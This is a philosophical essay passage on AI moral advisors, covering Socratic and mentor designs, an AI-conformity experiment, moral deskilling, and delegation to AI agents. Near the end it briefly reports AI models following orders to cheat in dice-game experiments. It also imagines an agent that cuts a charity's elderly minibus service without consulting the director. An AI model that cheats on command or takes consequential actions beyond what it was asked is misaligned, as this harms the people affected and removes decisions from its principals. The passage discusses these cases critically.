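Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, and Lara developed the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). The user suggests an answer to a moral question, and the assistant looks for weaknesses in the facts, concepts and logic behind it. It also explains what the main ethical theories imply and suggests how to carry out a decision. It favours no particular moral values. Lara wants it to help users imagine how other people think and feel, but argues that this is still neutral, because people can understand someone's suffering without wanting to relieve it.

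Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, support the Socratic approach by distinguishing two ways of learning. You can tell a friend that it is raining, or you can point to the window. If you point, she sees for herself and does not have to trust you. An "authority machine" tells its users what to do, whereas an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about. An inspiration machine can ask questions, explain a theory or even make a claim, as long as users treat the claim as something to test. Landes and colleagues argue that people who understand *why* an act is wrong can deal with new cases and justify themselves to others.

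Suppose Nadia's brother asks her for a loan of £2,000, and she suspects he will gamble it away. The three designs would divide the work differently.

| Design | What Nadia puts in | What comes out | What is left to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor that applies her principles | Her principles, such as putting family first | A recommendation to lend him the money | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation |
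| Socratic assistant | A tentative answer: she should lend it, because loyalty matters | Facts about gambling, and a question about whether paying for it is loyal | Defending or changing her answer, then deciding |
| Inspiration machine | The problem, and a willingness to argue with the reply | A question, a bit of theory or a claim to test | Working out why lending is right or wrong, then deciding |

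Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor starts from Nadia's own principles, so it is more like a better-informed Nadia than like the friend Boddington recommends.

Liu and colleagues doubt that a user has a stable set of principles to enter into an AI advisor. People's values change with time and circumstances, sometimes suddenly, as when they watched the video of George Floyd's murder. Some of this flexibility helps people respond to new situations, but an advisor working from their earlier principles would treat it as a mistake.

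Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept the advice they like and reject the rest. If the system learned from these reactions, it could start giving users advice that matched what they already believed. They borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so choosing an adviser is part of making the decision. Boddington's advice to choose a friend unlike oneself would help, but the people who need it most may be the least likely to follow it.

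Another of their arguments is less convincing. They say that Nadia must already know what good moral advice is to tell it from bad, and then she hardly needs an advisor. But people often recognise a good point they would never have thought of themselves, and they couldn't learn anything from a friend otherwise.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, see a dilemma for such advisors. If the advisors work from users' own values, they may make people with bad values more consistently bad. If they promote better values, users who disagree can only obey or carry on as before. The dilemma leaves out persuasion, since a machine could give people reasons to change their minds, as a friend might.

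Volkman and Gabriels find the Socratic assistant too bland, because the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They would prefer several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, to argue with one another and with the user. An AI version of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus might ask Nadia which parts of her brother's life she can control, while an AI Confucius might ask what a sister owes her family. This design comes closest to Boddington's friend, who is useful because she sees things differently. Volkman and Gabriels also share Boddington's preferred description, calling the mentors tools that are more like books than people. They admit that so many opinions could make moral decisions harder, but think the difficulty is good for people. However, Nadia could still consult only the mentor that tells her to lend the money.

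None of these designs does much to help people who know what is right but fail to do it. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as improving people's motives, and they hope that people who think a problem through will care more about acting well. But Nadia could explain clearly why she ought to refuse her brother and still give him the money when he starts to cry.

### When a machine gives reasons

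Landes and colleagues worry that people will follow a machine unthinkingly if it does not explain its advice. An experiment suggests that explanations may make people *more* likely to follow it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (June 2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard someone else's answers, which in 12 of the dilemmas went against generally accepted moral norms.

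Some participants heard these answers from six people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. Others heard them from a recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. For some of these listeners, the recording included a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option "preserves more lives".

The voice that gave reasons had more influence than the one that gave only answers, and about as much as the six people. But each group had roughly 40 participants, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the voice that gave reasons and the human majority.

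Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the video-call group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the machine's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the majority mostly changed what people said, while the machine's reasons changed what they thought. In interviews, some who had heard the reasons insisted that the decision was entirely their own.

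They may have been right. Boddington wants people to listen to reasons and then make up their own minds, and perhaps they did. But they may also have deferred to the machine without realising it. Researchers could test this by giving some people strong reasons and others weak ones. If both were equally persuasive, people would probably be responding more to how an explanation sounds than to its content.

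The paper is also unclear about its main measure. It treats answers close to the control group's as a sign of conformity, although the researchers wrote the scripted answers to contradict that group. A literal reading would reverse the result, so the finding needs a clearer replication.

### Sharing what people know

Boddington's one concrete suggestion is that AI might reduce failures of communication. For example, staff on each of three hospital wards may have noticed that the same surgeon's patients do badly, without knowing that the other wards have noticed it too. An AI system that read every incident report could connect these observations. This would help managers notice a moral question, but they might still ignore it to protect the hospital's reputation. Boddington recognises this problem and remarks that communication is no good "if nobody is listening".

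In her Aeon essay, Boddington contrasts self-driving cars, whose crashes are easy to count, with hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League, an American campaign group, was working with researchers at Berkeley on a system to detect hate speech online. A machine could classify remarks faster and more consistently than people, but people disagree about which are hateful and which are banter. Boddington fears that enthusiasm for the technology could push the unsettled debate about free speech in one direction. The hospital system would face a similar limit, because counting the deaths among the surgeon's patients would not show how many should end a career.

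In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on disagreements about values. Participants wrote down their opinions on social and political questions, and the AI drafted a statement that their group might agree on. Participants then criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. The study's 5,734 participants tended to prefer the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

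This is an encouraging early test of Boddington's idea, because the mediator helped people understand one another and left the judging to them. But a group can agree on something terrible, as eighteenth-century landowners might have agreed on hanging sheep thieves. The participants had also chosen to join a discussion, unlike hospital managers who would prefer not to hear about the surgeon.

### Craft and moral deskilling

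Boddington ends the paper by comparing life with AI to learning a craft, which Plato and Aristotle used as an analogy for virtue. Skilled craftworkers understand their tools, and what they make is fully their own. The work also teaches them patience, attention and perseverance, which they couldn't gain by buying a better tool.

The boy in the Aeon essay, whose robot cuts out his biscuits, gets better biscuits but does not become more patient. Boddington suggests that he would have a better claim to them if he had designed and built the robot. His grandmother fondly remembers the lopsided ones her son once made, with their grubby fingerprints. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a similar idea from the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who believed that imperfections let people see the mind of the maker.

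Imperfections are less appealing in moral decisions, where a judge's mistake can lead to a wrongful conviction. The comparison works better when effort is part of what makes the result valuable. Suppose a man wants to write to a friend whose wife has died. If he drafts the letter himself and asks an AI whether anything in it might hurt, he has to think about his friend. An AI might write a more graceful letter, but he could send it without thinking about his friend.

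The philosopher Shannon Vallor, one of Liu's co-authors, warned in 2015 that relying on technology could cause moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. As Landes and colleagues explain her argument, people learn to act well by repeatedly working out what matters in particular situations. If machines do this for them, their skill and motivation may weaken. Landes and colleagues add that no other skill makes up for being unable to judge right from wrong, whereas someone who forgets how to read a map may learn something equally useful instead.

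Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who navigates a city expertly with an app but would be almost helpless without it. The app may also make her a safer driver, since it shows her the speed limits. There is little evidence that any AI moral advisor has had the same mixed effect, though it is easy to imagine one that would.

Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 937 papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Of these, 584 were empirical, and only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI. The work on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual and narrative reviews, though one classroom study found a modest effect. Žnidarič and colleagues set out to find harm and did not assess the quality of individual studies, so their review is more likely to overstate the evidence of harm than understate it. However, they looked for papers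 on AI from 2023 onwards, and deskilling could take many years to show.

Moral skill may also decline more slowly than map-reading. A driver with an app may never open a map, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister still has to use their own judgement with their children, colleagues and neighbours that day.

Even if people lose some skill, that may not matter as long as they act better. If the taxi driver hits fewer cyclists, for example, her poor sense of direction seems a minor loss. Liu and colleagues point out that utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, have the least reason to object to an artificial moral advisor.

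In *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) asks whether AI will stretch people's minds or stunt them. His later essay in The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026), which Microsoft publishes, returns to John Stuart Mill's idea that people's choices shape who they are. If Mill was right, character is one of the results of a person's choices, so even someone who cares only about results has to count it. The cyclists' lives easily outweigh the driver's sense of direction. The letter is different because the widower also wants his friend to have thought about him.

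### When the tool does the work

Boddington says that people need mastery over their tools, and a hammer does nothing once its owner puts it down. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can set off actions that continue after the user cancels. The Prindle Institute imagines someone who asks an AI assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. The neighbour changes her mind, and the user cancels. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the contractor already has a work order, and an automatic reminder still goes out the next morning.

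Telakivi and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems from "AI-extenders", which become part of how a person thinks and acts. One of their examples is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch warns him that an attack is coming and suggests ways to calm down, but he still has to act on them himself. The watch fits Boddington's idea of a tool that strengthens moral agency. An autonomous system that apologised to his teammates for him would not, because Ilari could leave it to make amends in his place.

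Boddington's craftworkers also understand their tools, whereas AI systems sometimes puzzle even their developers. The comparison can still hold, because a potter can use a glaze without knowing its chemistry if she has seen it fired hundreds of times. People could get to know an AI agent in the same way if it behaved consistently. But during a long task it may face situations its user has never seen it handle, and the company may replace the model just as the user is getting used to it.

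Using an AI agent is more like managing an employee than using a hammer. Managing also takes skill, because a good manager gives clear instructions, checks the work and takes responsibility for the result. People can therefore delegate a task while keeping their moral agency. But managers also rely on their staff to object to bad orders, and in the dice-game experiments, AI models carried out orders to cheat much more often than people did.

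Long tasks can also raise moral questions that nobody expected. Suppose the director of a charity asks an AI agent to cut transport costs by a tenth, and it cancels the minibus that takes elderly people to lunch. The director never decided to leave them at home. The agent could have asked her first, but only if it had recognised that this was a moral matter. Boddington wants people to be good at recognising moral questions, but even a director who is excellent at this can't do it for a decision she never sees.
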